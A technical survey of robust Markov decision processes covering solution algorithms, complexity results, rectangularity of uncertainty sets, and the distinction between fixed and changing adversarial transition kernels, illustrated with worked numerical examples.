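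A planner who doesn't know $v^*$ can decide when to stop by checking how much one more round changes the guess. If the change is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ in every state, the guess is within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$. A policy that is optimal for this guess then has a worst-case value within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 0.18, so it guarantees a good policy only if the guess is fairly accurate.

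Robust policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. To evaluate the current policy, the planner solves the adversary's MDP. To improve it, the planner applies $T$ to the resulting values and, in every state, switches to the choice that attains the maximum. Suppose the conservation group starts with the policy of doing nothing, which has a worst-case value of 3.57. Managing this year and doing nothing afterwards would be worth $0.65+0.846\times3.57$, or about 3.67, so the group switches to managing. The new policy's worst-case value is 4.22. No action improves on it, so the algorithm stops.

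For sa-rectangular sets this always ends with an optimal policy, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and the values never go down. For convex s-rectangular sets, the error also shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ in each round, but the algorithm may approach the optimum without ever reaching it. If a policy is not optimal, there is always a change in a single state that raises at least one state's worst-case value and lowers none.

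Both algorithms have to compute $T$. In an ordinary MDP, one round of value iteration takes about $S^2A$ operations, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With an sa-rectangular set, the planner also has to minimise a linear function over each $\mathcal P_{sa}$, which is easy for many common shapes. With an s-rectangular set, it has to solve a small zero-sum game in every state. Policy iteration usually needs fewer rounds than value iteration, but each round takes more computation because it includes solving an MDP for the adversary.

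Linear programming, a third method for solving ordinary MDPs, is harder to extend to robust ones. The ordinary Bellman operator is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of $v$, whereas the robust operator combines a maximum with a minimum and is in general neither convex nor concave. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for sa-rectangular sets made of polytopes, but it has a separate block of variables for each of the $A^S$ deterministic policies and is probably of no practical use.

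### How hard the exact problem is

The algorithms above approximate the robust value to any desired accuracy. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Pérez (2026) studies how hard it is to solve the threshold problem, which is to decide exactly whether some policy has a worst-case return of at least a given number $\kappa$. The uncertainty sets are polytopes described by linear inequalities with rational coefficients.

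It matters how the input describes the polytopes. Earlier work had already shown that the problem is in both NP and coNP when the input lists every corner, which means that "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. But a polytope defined by a short list of inequalities can have an enormous number of corners. For example, a 30-dimensional cube is defined by 60 inequalities and has about a billion corners.

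For sa-rectangular sets, Pérez proves that one can compute the worst-case value of a deterministic stationary policy in polynomial time. The value of such a policy is the largest $v$ that satisfies

$$v(s)\le r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } p\in\mathcal P_{s\pi(s)}.$$

This is a linear program with infinitely many constraints. Write the polytope for state $s$ as the set of all $p$ with $D_s\,p\le b_s$, where $D_s$ is a matrix and $b_s$ a vector. Linear programming duality replaces all the constraints for that state by

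$$v(s)+b_s^\top w_s\le r(s,\pi(s)),\qquad -D_s^\top w_s=\gamma v,\qquad w_s\ge0,$$

with one new variable in $w_s$ for each inequality. To see that these conditions are sufficient, take any $p$ in the polytope. Then

$$\gamma\,p^\top v=-w_s^\top D_s\,p\ge-w_s^\top b_s\ge v(s)-r(s,\pi(s)),$$

which is the original constraint. Duality also ensures that a suitable $w_s$ exists whenever the original constraints hold. The new program is only polynomially larger than the description of the robust MDP.

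The threshold problem is therefore in NP for these sets. A deterministic stationary policy that reaches the threshold is a short proof of a "yes" answer, and anyone can check it by solving the linear program.

Pérez uses the same result to show that a version of policy iteration that also discards actions once they are provably suboptimal finishes after at most $S^2A/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is polynomial for a fixed discount factor, but not when the discount factor is part of the input, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be exponentially large in the number of digits needed to write $\gamma$. For example, $\gamma=0.999999$ has only six decimal places, but $1/(1-\gamma)$ is a million.

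For convex s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may have irrational probabilities, as the two keys show, so one cannot simply write it down and check it. Pérez instead expresses the threshold problem as a logical statement about real numbers: there exist action probabilities and values, with a value of at least $\kappa$ for the starting state, such that the worst-case inequalities hold for all kernels in the set. A computer can decide statements of this form using a polynomial amount of memory, which places the problem in PSPACE. This is an upper bound, so the problem may be easier.

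There is also evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm for the general threshold problem would be hard to find, even for sa-rectangular sets. In a parity game, two players move a token along the arrows of a graph whose nodes carry numbers, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is odd or even. Researchers have long known that deciding the winner is in both NP and coNP, and they have a nearly polynomial algorithm, but they don't know whether a polynomial one exists.

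Pérez shows how to turn a parity game into a robust MDP. An earlier reduction turns the parity game into a game with discounted rewards, in which an opponent picks the next state after each of the planner's actions. One can represent this opponent by letting $\mathcal P_{sa}$ contain every distribution over the states the opponent could pick. The value of the game is then the robust value, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would also solve parity games in polynomial time. This does not conflict with the result for policy iteration, because the discount factor in the reduction gets closer to 1 as the games grow instead of staying fixed.

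Robust MDPs can also be useful when the transition kernel is known. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states of an ordinary MDP behave, now and in the future. Pérez constructs a robust MDP whose states are pairs of the original states. The planner chooses the action that most distinguishes the two states, and its reward is the gap between their immediate rewards, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The adversary chooses a joint distribution over the two next states that keeps them as similar as possible while matching each state's transition probabilities. The robust value of a pair equals the bisimulation distance between its two states. In Pérez's experiments, robust policy iteration computed these distances more efficiently than the standard fixed-point method.

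## Uncertainty that links different states

One unknown cause often affects the transitions in several states at once. For the machine, oil quality could be such a cause. A rectangular set ignores these links, so the adversary can combine worst cases that cannot occur together.

Suppose the machine contains one of two oils, and the operator doesn't know which. With the poor oil, running hard breaks the machine with probability 0.3, and a broken machine always works again after one step. With the good oil, the risk is 0.1, but a broken machine works again with probability 0.5 at each step. Running hard forever is worth about 7.87 with the poor oil and 8.59 with the good oil. Running gently carries no risk and is worth 7.5, so running hard is better with either oil.

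The smallest rectangular set that contains both cases also contains a machine that breaks with probability 0.3 and is slow to repair. Running hard is worth only 6.71 on that machine, so a planner who uses the rectangular set runs gently. The guarantee of 7.5 is valid, but the planner gives up reward whichever oil is in the machine. The main objection to rectangular sets is that they can make the planner too cautious.

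### One parameter in two states

An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows that keeping the link has its own drawbacks. A street seller will spend one day in one of two towns. The probability of rain, $p$, is the same in both towns and may be anything from 0 to 1. In the first town she sells ice cream, which earns 1 if it is dry and nothing if it rains. In the second she can stay closed and earn nothing, or sell umbrellas, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it is dry.

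If she knows she is going to the second town, staying closed gives her the best guarantee, because selling umbrellas with any positive probability would lose money on average if $p=0$.

Now suppose that a fair coin decides the town, and she has to choose her policy before the toss. If she sells umbrellas with probability $z$ in the second town, her expected return is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\,z\,(2p-1).$$

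With $z=\tfrac12$ this is $\tfrac14$ for every $p$, because rain lowers her payoff in the first town as much as it raises her payoff in the second. Always staying closed guarantees only 0, since rain could be certain, and always selling umbrellas also guarantees only 0, since dry weather could be certain. The best policy must therefore randomise, and it differs from the best policy for starting in the second town. No single policy is optimal for both starting distributions, whereas with a convex rectangular set some policy is always optimal for every starting distribution.

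The conflict arises only because the starting state is random. Grand-Clément proves that for any uncertainty set, some policy is optimal from every known starting state, although its later actions may have to depend on the starting state.

The seller also has to stick to her plan. Once she arrives in the second town, the ice cream no longer offsets a loss on umbrellas, and if she recalculated the worst case there, she would stay closed. A robust Bellman equation determines each state's decision in this way, without including what might have happened elsewhere. It gives a value of 0 here, the same as if the weather in the two towns were unrelated.

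### Evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors to show that a fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard to compute. The proof uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes along the arrows of a graph that visit every node exactly once and return to their start. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is NP-complete.

Let the $n$ nodes of the graph be the states of a robust MDP with only one action. The adversary divides the probability in each state among the outgoing arrows, but the probabilities on the arrows into each state must also add up to 1. This second condition links the states. The planner starts at one node and receives a reward of 1 on every visit to it and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary wants to keep the process away from that node.

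Because of the condition on incoming arrows, the process spends equal time, in the long run, at all the nodes it keeps visiting. The average time between visits to the starting node is therefore at most $n$. The function $\gamma^x$ is convex, so for a given average, any variation in the return time raises the planner's discounted reward. It follows that

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n},$$

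with equality only if the adversary can make the process return after exactly $n$ steps every time.

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can follow it and attain this bound. Conversely, if a permitted kernel attains the bound, then by a theorem of Birkhoff it is an average of permutations, which give every node exactly one arrow in and one arrow out. If the starting node's cycle in one of these permutations had fewer than $n$ nodes, the process would sometimes come back to the start in fewer than $n$ steps, and the kernel would not attain the bound. Each of these cycles must therefore be Hamiltonian. So an algorithm that could compare the worst-case return with $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ could also decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

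With four nodes and $\gamma=0.9$, an adversary that can follow a Hamiltonian cycle lowers the return to 2.91. If it can only alternate the process between the starting node and one neighbour, the return is 5.26. Without the condition on incoming arrows, the set would be rectangular and the adversary would be solving an ordinary MDP.

A planner with a short list of possible kernels can avoid this difficulty by evaluating the policy under each one. But finding a good policy can still be hard. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, proved that for a finite list of kernels and any fixed discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy whose worst-case cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, for any

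$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, this covers errors of up to 3.6, when the total cost is at most 10. Links between rewards can also make the problem NP-hard, even if the transitions are sa-rectangular. This happens when the cost function comes from a finite list, as it does for a planner who has to keep several different costs below a limit.

### Why rectangularity is hard to relax

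Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked for which uncertainty sets dynamic programming always gives the right answer. For a stationary policy $\pi$ and rewards $r(s,a,s')$ that may now depend on the next state, let $u^\pi$ be the solution of the worst-case Bellman equation from the last section, which allows a different minimising kernel for every state. They call $\mathcal P$ "s-tractable" if $u^\pi$ gives the true worst-case return for all stationary policies, rewards, starting distributions and discount factors in $[0,1)$.

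For compact sets, they prove that this is equivalent to a "simultaneous solvability property": for any numbers $U(s,a,s')$, there must be one kernel in $\mathcal P$ that minimises

$$\sum_{a,s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s')$$

in every state at once.

To see why this is necessary, suppose the rewards are $U$, $\gamma=0$, and the planner starts in a random state and takes a random action. The Bellman equation then gives the average of the separate minima. The true worst case is the minimum of the average, which is higher unless a single kernel attains all the separate minima. No kernel does so in the seller's problem, because the worst case is $p=1$ in the first town and $p=0$ in the second.

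Grand-Clément's notes show that a compact set has this property exactly when its convex hull is s-rectangular. If the hull is not s-rectangular, combining transition probabilities at different states from different kernels in the hull can produce a kernel outside it, and some linear function is smaller at this kernel than anywhere in the hull. But if the property held, one kernel in the set would minimise the function's contribution from every state at once, so no such combination could give a smaller value.

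The result is about the hull because a linear function over a set attains its minimum at an extreme point. Suppose there are two states with one action each, and the pair of transition probabilities can be $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ or $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. This set isn't rectangular because it includes the midpoint, but the adversary never needs that point, so dynamic programming still gives the correct worst case.

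Requiring a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution leads to the same condition. Suppose there are at least two states and two actions, and $\mathcal P$ is compact and convex. Then such a policy exists for all rewards and discount factors if and only if $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular, even if the policy can depend on the history. If the policy must also be deterministic, the convex hull of $\mathcal P$ must be sa-rectangular, and the theorem no longer needs to assume that $\mathcal P$ is convex.

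These theorems require dynamic programming to work for all rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state, and they consider Bellman equations on the original states only, so they do not show that every non-rectangular problem is hard. The word "tractable" suggests a broader claim, and the journal version, published in 2026 as *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses "DP-compatible" instead. Several compromises work by dropping one of the requirements.

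### Factor models

In an r-rectangular set, the transition probabilities are mixtures of $r$ uncertain distributions, called factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^r u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s'),\qquad w_i\in\mathcal W_i.$$

The planner knows the weights $u_i(s,a)$, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ separately. For example, a disease might progress in one of a few ways, each uncertain, and the patient's condition and treatment determine how likely each one is. Goh and coauthors introduced the model in 2018 to evaluate given policies, and used robust MDPs to compare two guidelines for colorectal cancer screening. Goyal and Grand-Clément extended the model to finding optimal policies in 2023.

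If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst-case average of the next value is

$$\sum_{i=1}^r u_i(s,a)\ \min_{w_i\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,v(s').$$

The minimisation does not involve $s$ or $a$, so the same factors are worst for every state-action pair. In each round of value iteration, the planner therefore solves $r$ small minimisation problems instead of one for each pair. At least one optimal policy is stationary and deterministic.

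However, an r-rectangular set gives no better guarantee than an sa-rectangular one, because every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over the r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. Grand-Clément and colleagues found the same equivalence, with sa- or s-rectangular sets, for several other non-rectangular models. They conclude that it "severely undermines" the usefulness of these models, which were meant to be less conservative.

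The nonnegative weights help to explain this, because they make a change in a factor move the transition probabilities in the same direction in every state that uses it. A factor model therefore cannot represent the two oils, since switching from good to poor oil makes a working machine more likely to be broken at the next step and a broken machine more likely to be working. A planner could exploit opposing effects of this kind.

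If rewards can depend on the next state, the equivalence fails and the problem becomes hard even with one factor. In Grand-Clément's proof, which he found with the help of ChatGPT, the adversary chooses a distribution over the nodes of a graph, and every step after the start draws a new node from it. The planner earns 1 if two consecutive nodes are the same or have no edge between them, and 0 otherwise. The adversary does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest clique, a group of nodes that are all joined to one another. If that clique has $\omega$ nodes and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the worst-case return is $1/\omega$. Computing a policy's worst-case return would therefore give the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find.

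### Limiting how often the adversary deviates

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a different restriction in 2012, under the name "Lightning Does not Strike Twice". The planner has a best estimate $\hat P$ of the kernel, and the adversary may depart from it at most a fixed number of times along any path. With $m$ departures left, the planner's value satisfies

$$v_m(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_m(s'),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_{m-1}(s')\Big\}\Big].$$

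The adversary either follows the estimate or uses up one departure. With none left, the problem is an ordinary MDP with kernel $\hat P$.

Suppose an unprotected tiger population normally faces an extinction risk of 0.08 a year, but the risk can rise to 0.2 in a limited number of bad years. Doing nothing is worth 5.81 with no bad years to come, 5.19 with one, 4.73 with two and 4.41 with three. With four, it is worth 4.17, which is less than the 4.22 from always protecting the tigers. The conservation group should therefore pay for protection only if it thinks there could be at least four bad years.

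In general the best action depends on how many departures the adversary has left, so the planner has to know when one has happened. That is a strong assumption, because the next state may not reveal the departure. If the tigers survive the year, the group cannot tell from this whether the risk was 0.08 or 0.2.

In 2016 the same researchers generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, for problems with a finite horizon in which the process visits each state at most once. After every step, the planner learns which transition probabilities the adversary chose and rules out the kernels that don't match. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states whose transitions are still unknown, the set of remaining possibilities is always one of at most $k$ sets. The planner includes in the state which of these sets currently applies, which multiplies the number of states by at most $k$, and then uses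 dynamic programming.

An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, and a limit of $K$ departures gives $k=K+1$. The example with two oils has $k=3$, because the planner may still consider both oils possible, know the oil is the poor one, or know it is the good one. The seller's problem isn't k-rectangular for any finite $k$, since each value of $p$ in one town leaves a different possibility for the other.

This approach can preserve links that a factor model cannot, but the planner must observe the transition probabilities themselves. In the oil example, the operator would learn after one step which oil the machine contains. The number $k$ can also be very large, and it is unclear how to extend the method to problems that never end.

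### Policy gradients and a false guarantee

Projected subgradient descent finds a worst-case kernel for the current policy, computes how the cost under that kernel changes with the action probabilities, and takes a small step that lowers the cost. It then projects the result back onto the set of valid policies. These steps don't need a Bellman equation, so the method works with any uncertainty set for which the planner can find the worst kernel, such as a short list of kernels.

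The worst-case cost $J(\pi)$ is not convex in the policy, so the method could stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Subgradient dominance would rule this out. It requires a constant $D$ such that, for every policy,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le D\,G(\pi),\qquad G(\pi)=\min_{g\in\partial J(\pi)}\max_{\pi'}\ \langle \pi-\pi',\,g\rangle,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The set $\partial J(\pi)$ contains the gradient under each worst-case kernel and all averages of these gradients. If $G(\pi)=0$, no direction promises an improvement to first order, and the inequality then implies that $\pi$ is optimal. An ordinary MDP satisfies it if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

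Several papers, including an earlier one by Kitamura and coauthors, claimed that the property holds for every compact uncertainty set. In April 2026, Kitamura and colleagues showed that the claim is false with a counterexample that has three states, two actions and two deterministic kernels, with $\gamma=0.9$. Leaving the state $s_+$ has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. The process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each, and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1. Always taking action $a_1$ has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Always taking $a_2$ has a worst-case cost of 0.505, yet every small change to that policy increases its worst-case cost.

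The following transitions give exactly these costs. Under the first kernel, $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ from both $s_1$ and $s_2$, while $a_2$ moves the process from $s_1$ to $s_+$ but keeps it in $s_2$ if it is already there. From $s_+$ the process moves to $s_2$. The second kernel is the same with $s_1$ and $s_2$ exchanged. Suppose a planner who always takes $a_2$ starts to take $a_1$ occasionally in $s_1$. Under the first kernel this helps slightly, because it delays the move to $s_+$. Under the second kernel the harm is much larger than that benefit, because $a_1$ moves the process from $s_1$, where $a_2$ would have kept it, to $s_2$, from which $a_2$ leads to $s_+$. The adversary can always pick the kernel under which the change hurts, so the planner would have to pass through a range of worse policies to reach the good one.

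Kitamura and colleagues prove that, if the step size is small enough, the descent method started at this local optimum never moves any action probability by more than three times the step size. Their hardness result for finite lists also implies that, unless P = NP, no choice of starting policy or step size can make the method find near-optimal policies in polynomially many steps for all such lists.

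They do recover the property under either of two conditions, again assuming that every state is a possible starting state. One is that each policy has only one worst-case kernel. The other is that, among each policy's worst-case kernels, one gives the highest long-run cost for every state-action pair at once. The second condition covers sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. In these cases the number of steps needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at most like $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error may take 16 times as many. The bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ for $\gamma=0.9$. Kitamura and colleagues do not know whether the rate is the best possible.

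A planner can make the worst kernel unique by penalizing the adversary for the squared distance between its kernel and a reference kernel. If the penalty is large enough, this works for any convex set, including one that links different states. But this changes the problem, because the adversary now has a reason to stay close to the reference.

Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that subgradient dominance also holds for s-rectangular sets, but the question remains open. They give an s-rectangular example that has the property without meeting either condition. Robust value iteration already solves s-rectangular problems when the sets are convex.

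## Whether the adversary chooses once or at every step

In the last section, the operator could run the machine hard because the oil, though unknown, stayed the same. If somebody could change the oil at every step, after checking whether the machine works, they could combine the worst effects of both oils, so the operator should run the machine gently. The same uncertainty set can therefore describe a problem where the kernel is unknown but fixed, or one where the adversary may choose a new kernel from the set at every step.

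### A junction with one unknown

An example from Grand-Clément makes the two problems easy to compare. From a junction, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise. Action 2 leads to the good state with probability $1-p$ and to the bad state otherwise. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the junction. The discount factor is 0.9.

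Rewards can arrive only at every second step, so a planner who always reached the good state would earn

$$0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots=\frac{0.9}{1-0.81}\approx4.74.$$

A stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability $x$ reaches the good state with probability $xp+(1-x)(1-p)$ on each visit, and earns 4.74 times that.

Suppose first that $p$ is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The worst case for a stationary policy is then $4.74\min\{x,1-x\}$. The best choice is $x=\tfrac12$, which guarantees 2.37. But the first visit shows which action works. A planner who tosses a coin on the first visit, and afterwards repeats the action if it led to the good state and switches if it didn't, earns

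$$0.9\Big(\frac12+\frac{0.81}{1-0.81}\Big)\approx4.29$$

for both values of $p$. No policy guarantees more. If we average over the two values of $p$, the first visit is worth exactly 0.45 under every policy, and the later visits are worth at most 3.84.

Now let $p$ be any fixed number from 0 to 1. If the adversary chooses $p=\tfrac12$, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so the outcomes contain no useful information and every policy earns 2.37. Tossing a coin on every visit earns 2.37 for every $p$, so 2.37 is the best guarantee.

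The adapting policy also guarantees 2.37, but it can earn more. After the first visit it settles on action 1 with probability $p$ and on action 2 with probability $1-p$, so on later visits it reaches the good state with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is above one half unless $p=\tfrac12$. If $p=0.8$, the adapting policy earns 3.06 and the coin tosser still earns 2.37. So even when a theorem shows that some stationary policy has the best guarantee, a planner may still gain by learning.

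Next, suppose the adversary chooses $p$ again on each visit, before it sees the action but with full knowledge of the past and of the planner's policy. It can always make the more likely action fail, so no policy guarantees more than 2.37. Tossing a coin on every visit still guarantees that much. The adapting policy gets only 0.45, because after the first visit the adversary knows which action is coming and makes it fail every time.

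If the adversary sees the action before it chooses $p$, it can send the planner to the bad state on every visit, so every policy earns 0. Every policy also earns 0 in the worst case under a fixed kernel if each action has its own unknown probability, since both probabilities can then be 0.

| How the adversary chooses $p$ | Coin toss on every visit | Adapting after the first visit | Best guarantee |
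|---|---|---|---|
| Once, either 0 or 1 | 2.37 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Once, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| On every visit, before the action | 2.37 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| On every visit, after the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the two problems often have the same value

An adversary that sees the current state before it chooses can combine any permitted choice in this state with any permitted choice in the next one, so links between states no longer restrict it, as in the oils example. Grand-Clément shows that this adversary is as powerful as if the uncertainty set were the smallest s-rectangular set containing $\mathcal P$, or the smallest sa-rectangular set if it also sees the action. In both cases some stationary policy is optimal, and the worst response to a stationary policy is a single kernel from the larger set, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice between steps.

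For a convex s-rectangular set, the best guarantee is therefore the same whether the adversary chooses the kernel once or at every step. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) trace this result to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on games and note that it answers questions Iyengar had raised about the two kinds of adversary.

Part of the proof is immediate. An adversary that may change the kernel can also leave it alone, so the guarantee against it cannot be higher. For the other part, let $v^*$ be the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator, which is the best guarantee against a fixed kernel, and let $\pi^*$ be the stationary policy that attains it. By the definition of the operator, whatever has happened so far and whichever permitted kernel the adversary now picks,

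$$\mathbb E\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma v^*(s_{t+1})\mid\text{history}\big]\ \ge\ v^*(s_t).$$

Applying this inequality $n$ times gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\gamma^n\,\mathbb E\big[v^*(s_n)\big]\ \ge\ v^*(s_0).$$

As $n$ grows, the second term on the left vanishes, so $\pi^*$ earns at least $v^*(s_0)$ even if the kernel keeps changing.

The conservation group from the section on rectangular sets therefore does not need to know whether the extinction risk is constant or varies from year to year within the same interval. Its set is sa-rectangular, so protecting the tigers guarantees 4.22 in both cases.

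Convexity matters only when the kernel is fixed. At the junction, as with the two keys, the agent can learn a fixed $p$ of 0 or 1 from what it observes. But a convex set also contains kernels such as $p=\tfrac12$, under which the outcomes vary as if the adversary were changing its choice, even though the kernel stays fixed. For sa-rectangular sets, the two problems have the same value even without convexity.

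A similar distinction applies when a fair coin, rather than an adversary, decides whether $p$ is 0 or 1. If the coin is tossed again before every visit, the planner effectively faces $p=\tfrac12$ and earns 2.37, but if it is tossed only once, the planner can learn the result and earn 4.29. Distributionally robust MDPs, in which the adversary picks a probability distribution over kernels, usually assume a new draw at every step. Grand-Clément shows that only the average kernel then matters, so if the adversary picks the distribution for each state separately and the possible averages form a closed convex set, the problem is an ordinary s-rectangular robust MDP. With a single draw at the start, the problem is NP-hard in general, even if there are only two possible kernels and the planner knows their probabilities.

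### An adversary that cannot see the current state

The adversary may also have to choose the whole kernel before it learns the current state. This makes no difference if the set is s-rectangular, since the adversary can choose separately for each state. If the set links the choices in different states, the adversary may do better by changing the kernel between steps than by keeping any fixed one.

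Suppose a process with two states pays 1 whenever it stays where it is, and the planner has no choices to make. At each step the adversary picks one probability $\lambda$ of going to the first state, which applies in both states. The process starts in the first state. By alternating between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the adversary makes the process move every time, and the return is 0. With a fixed $\lambda$ the process must sometimes stay put. At a discount factor of 0.9 the return is

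$$\lambda+9\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big),$$

which is at least 4.99. The set is convex, so convexity alone doesn't make the two problems equivalent.

Against a fixed stationary policy, this adversary faces a partially observed MDP, a problem in which the decision maker cannot see the state and acts on a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states. The adversary knows the previous state and action and the kernel it used, so its belief is simply the corresponding row of that kernel. Its best achievable value $w$ solves a Bellman equation over beliefs:

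$$w(b)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_s b(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_P(s,a)+\gamma\,w\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $r_P(s,a)$ is the expected reward under $P$, in case rewards depend on the next state. The right-hand side is again a contraction, so there is one solution, and the adversary needs to remember only its belief. The equation is harder to solve than the robust one because there are infinitely many beliefs.

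The planner may then want to change its policy over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the adversary doesn't know at first which of two states the process is in, but can work out the state at every later step because the transitions are deterministic. The planner's best policy takes the first action with probability 5/8 at the start and 1/2 afterwards, which guarantees 5/16, compared with 3/10 for the best stationary policy.

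### Robust MDPs as stochastic games

Shapley introduced zero-sum stochastic games in 1953. Two players with opposite interests choose actions in each state, and their choices determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Satia and Lave noted the connection to robust MDPs in 1973.

An sa-rectangular robust MDP is a game in which the players take turns. In state $s$ the planner picks an action $a$, which leads to an intermediate state $(s,a)$. The adversary then picks a distribution from $\mathcal P_{sa}$, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. This is a game of perfect information, because each player, when it moves, knows everything that has happened so far. Each step of the robust MDP takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is $\sqrt\gamma$, or about 0.95 for $\gamma=0.9$, with the rewards rescaled to match. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*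 (2026) states the equivalence for closed convex sets, where the optimal robust policy is the planner's equilibrium strategy.

With a convex s-rectangular set, the planner picks an action at the same time as the adversary picks an element of $\mathcal P_s$. Players in simultaneous-move games often have to randomise, as the planner did with the two keys. The adversary doesn't need to, because a convex set already contains the average of any kernels it might mix. A player in a stochastic game can always choose in each state separately, as rectangularity requires. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) notes that non-rectangular robust MDPs have no counterpart among stochastic games.

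Stochastic games and robust MDPs still differ in what the players may do and see. In a stochastic game, both players can react to the past and observe each other's past choices. In the usual robust MDP, the adversary picks one kernel at the start, and the planner sees only which state came next, not the probabilities it was drawn from. With discounting, these differences do not matter for the rectangular sets above, because each side has an optimal strategy that uses only the current state (or, for an adversary that moves second, the current state and action).

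### Long-run average reward

Some problems have no natural discount factor. The planner may then maximise the long-run average reward, which is the limit of the average over the first $T$ steps as $T$ goes to infinity. Rewards from any finite period do not affect this limit.

For sa-rectangular sets, most of the discounted theory carries over. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille prove that a stationary deterministic policy is optimal for any closed set, and that the best guarantee is the same whether the kernel is fixed or can change. They also found that a worst kernel may not exist, which earlier papers had overlooked. Suppose a process starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 and leaves it with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The adversary chooses $\alpha$, and can send up to a fraction $1-\alpha$ of departures to a permanent state with reward 0. The rest go to a permanent state with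 reward 1. If $\alpha=0.01$, the process eventually leaves and the average reward can be as low as 0.01. With a smaller $\alpha$, the adversary can push the average as close to 0 as it likes, but it can't reach 0, because at $\alpha=0$ the process never leaves and the average is 1.

The planner might also want a Blackwell optimal policy, meaning one policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Ordinary finite MDPs always have one, but an sa-rectangular robust MDP may not, because the worst-case values of two actions can cross infinitely often as the discount factor approaches 1. This happens only with oddly shaped uncertainty sets, not with the sets people use in practice. Even with the odd sets, for any given error, some stationary deterministic policy comes within that error of the optimum, measured in average reward per step, whenever the discount factor is high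 enough. Finding an average-optimal policy efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

With s-rectangular sets, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an opponent has one snowball and throws it with the same unknown probability at each step, while the planner chooses whether to hide or run. Running just as the opponent throws gives a reward of 0 forever. Running at any other moment, or hiding when the opponent throws, leads to safety, which gives a reward of 1 forever. If the planner hides and the opponent doesn't throw, the reward for that step is 0 and the game continues. Running with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step guarantees an average reward of $1-\varepsilon$, so the planner can get as close to 1 as it likes. It can't guarantee 1, because any chance of running carries some risk of being hit, and if it never runs, the opponent may never throw.

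The Big Match, a game from 1957, shows that stationary policies can be far from optimal. In each round the planner either continues or stops. Continuing gives a reward of 1 for that round with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Stopping ends the game and fixes the reward for every later round at 1 with probability $1-p$, and at 0 otherwise. The adversary chooses $p$ once, from 0 to 1.

Every stationary policy guarantees an average of 0. If the planner never stops, the adversary sets $p=0$. If the planner stops with positive probability in each round, it will stop sooner or later, and $p=1$ then makes the average 0. But the planner can toss a coin in the first round, stop on heads, and otherwise continue forever. This earns

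$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\,p=\tfrac12$$

for every $p$. No policy guarantees more, since every policy averages one half against $p=\tfrac12$. The planner doesn't even need to observe the outcomes here. It only has to treat the first round differently from the others.

With discounting, a stationary policy guarantees half the maximum if it stops with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ in each round. For $\gamma=0.9$ this probability is 1/11, so against $p=1$ the planner collects rewards for about ten rounds before it stops, and those rounds make up a large part of the discounted total. They contribute nothing to a long-run average, so the same policy then guarantees only 0, however close to 1 the $\gamma$ used to choose it.

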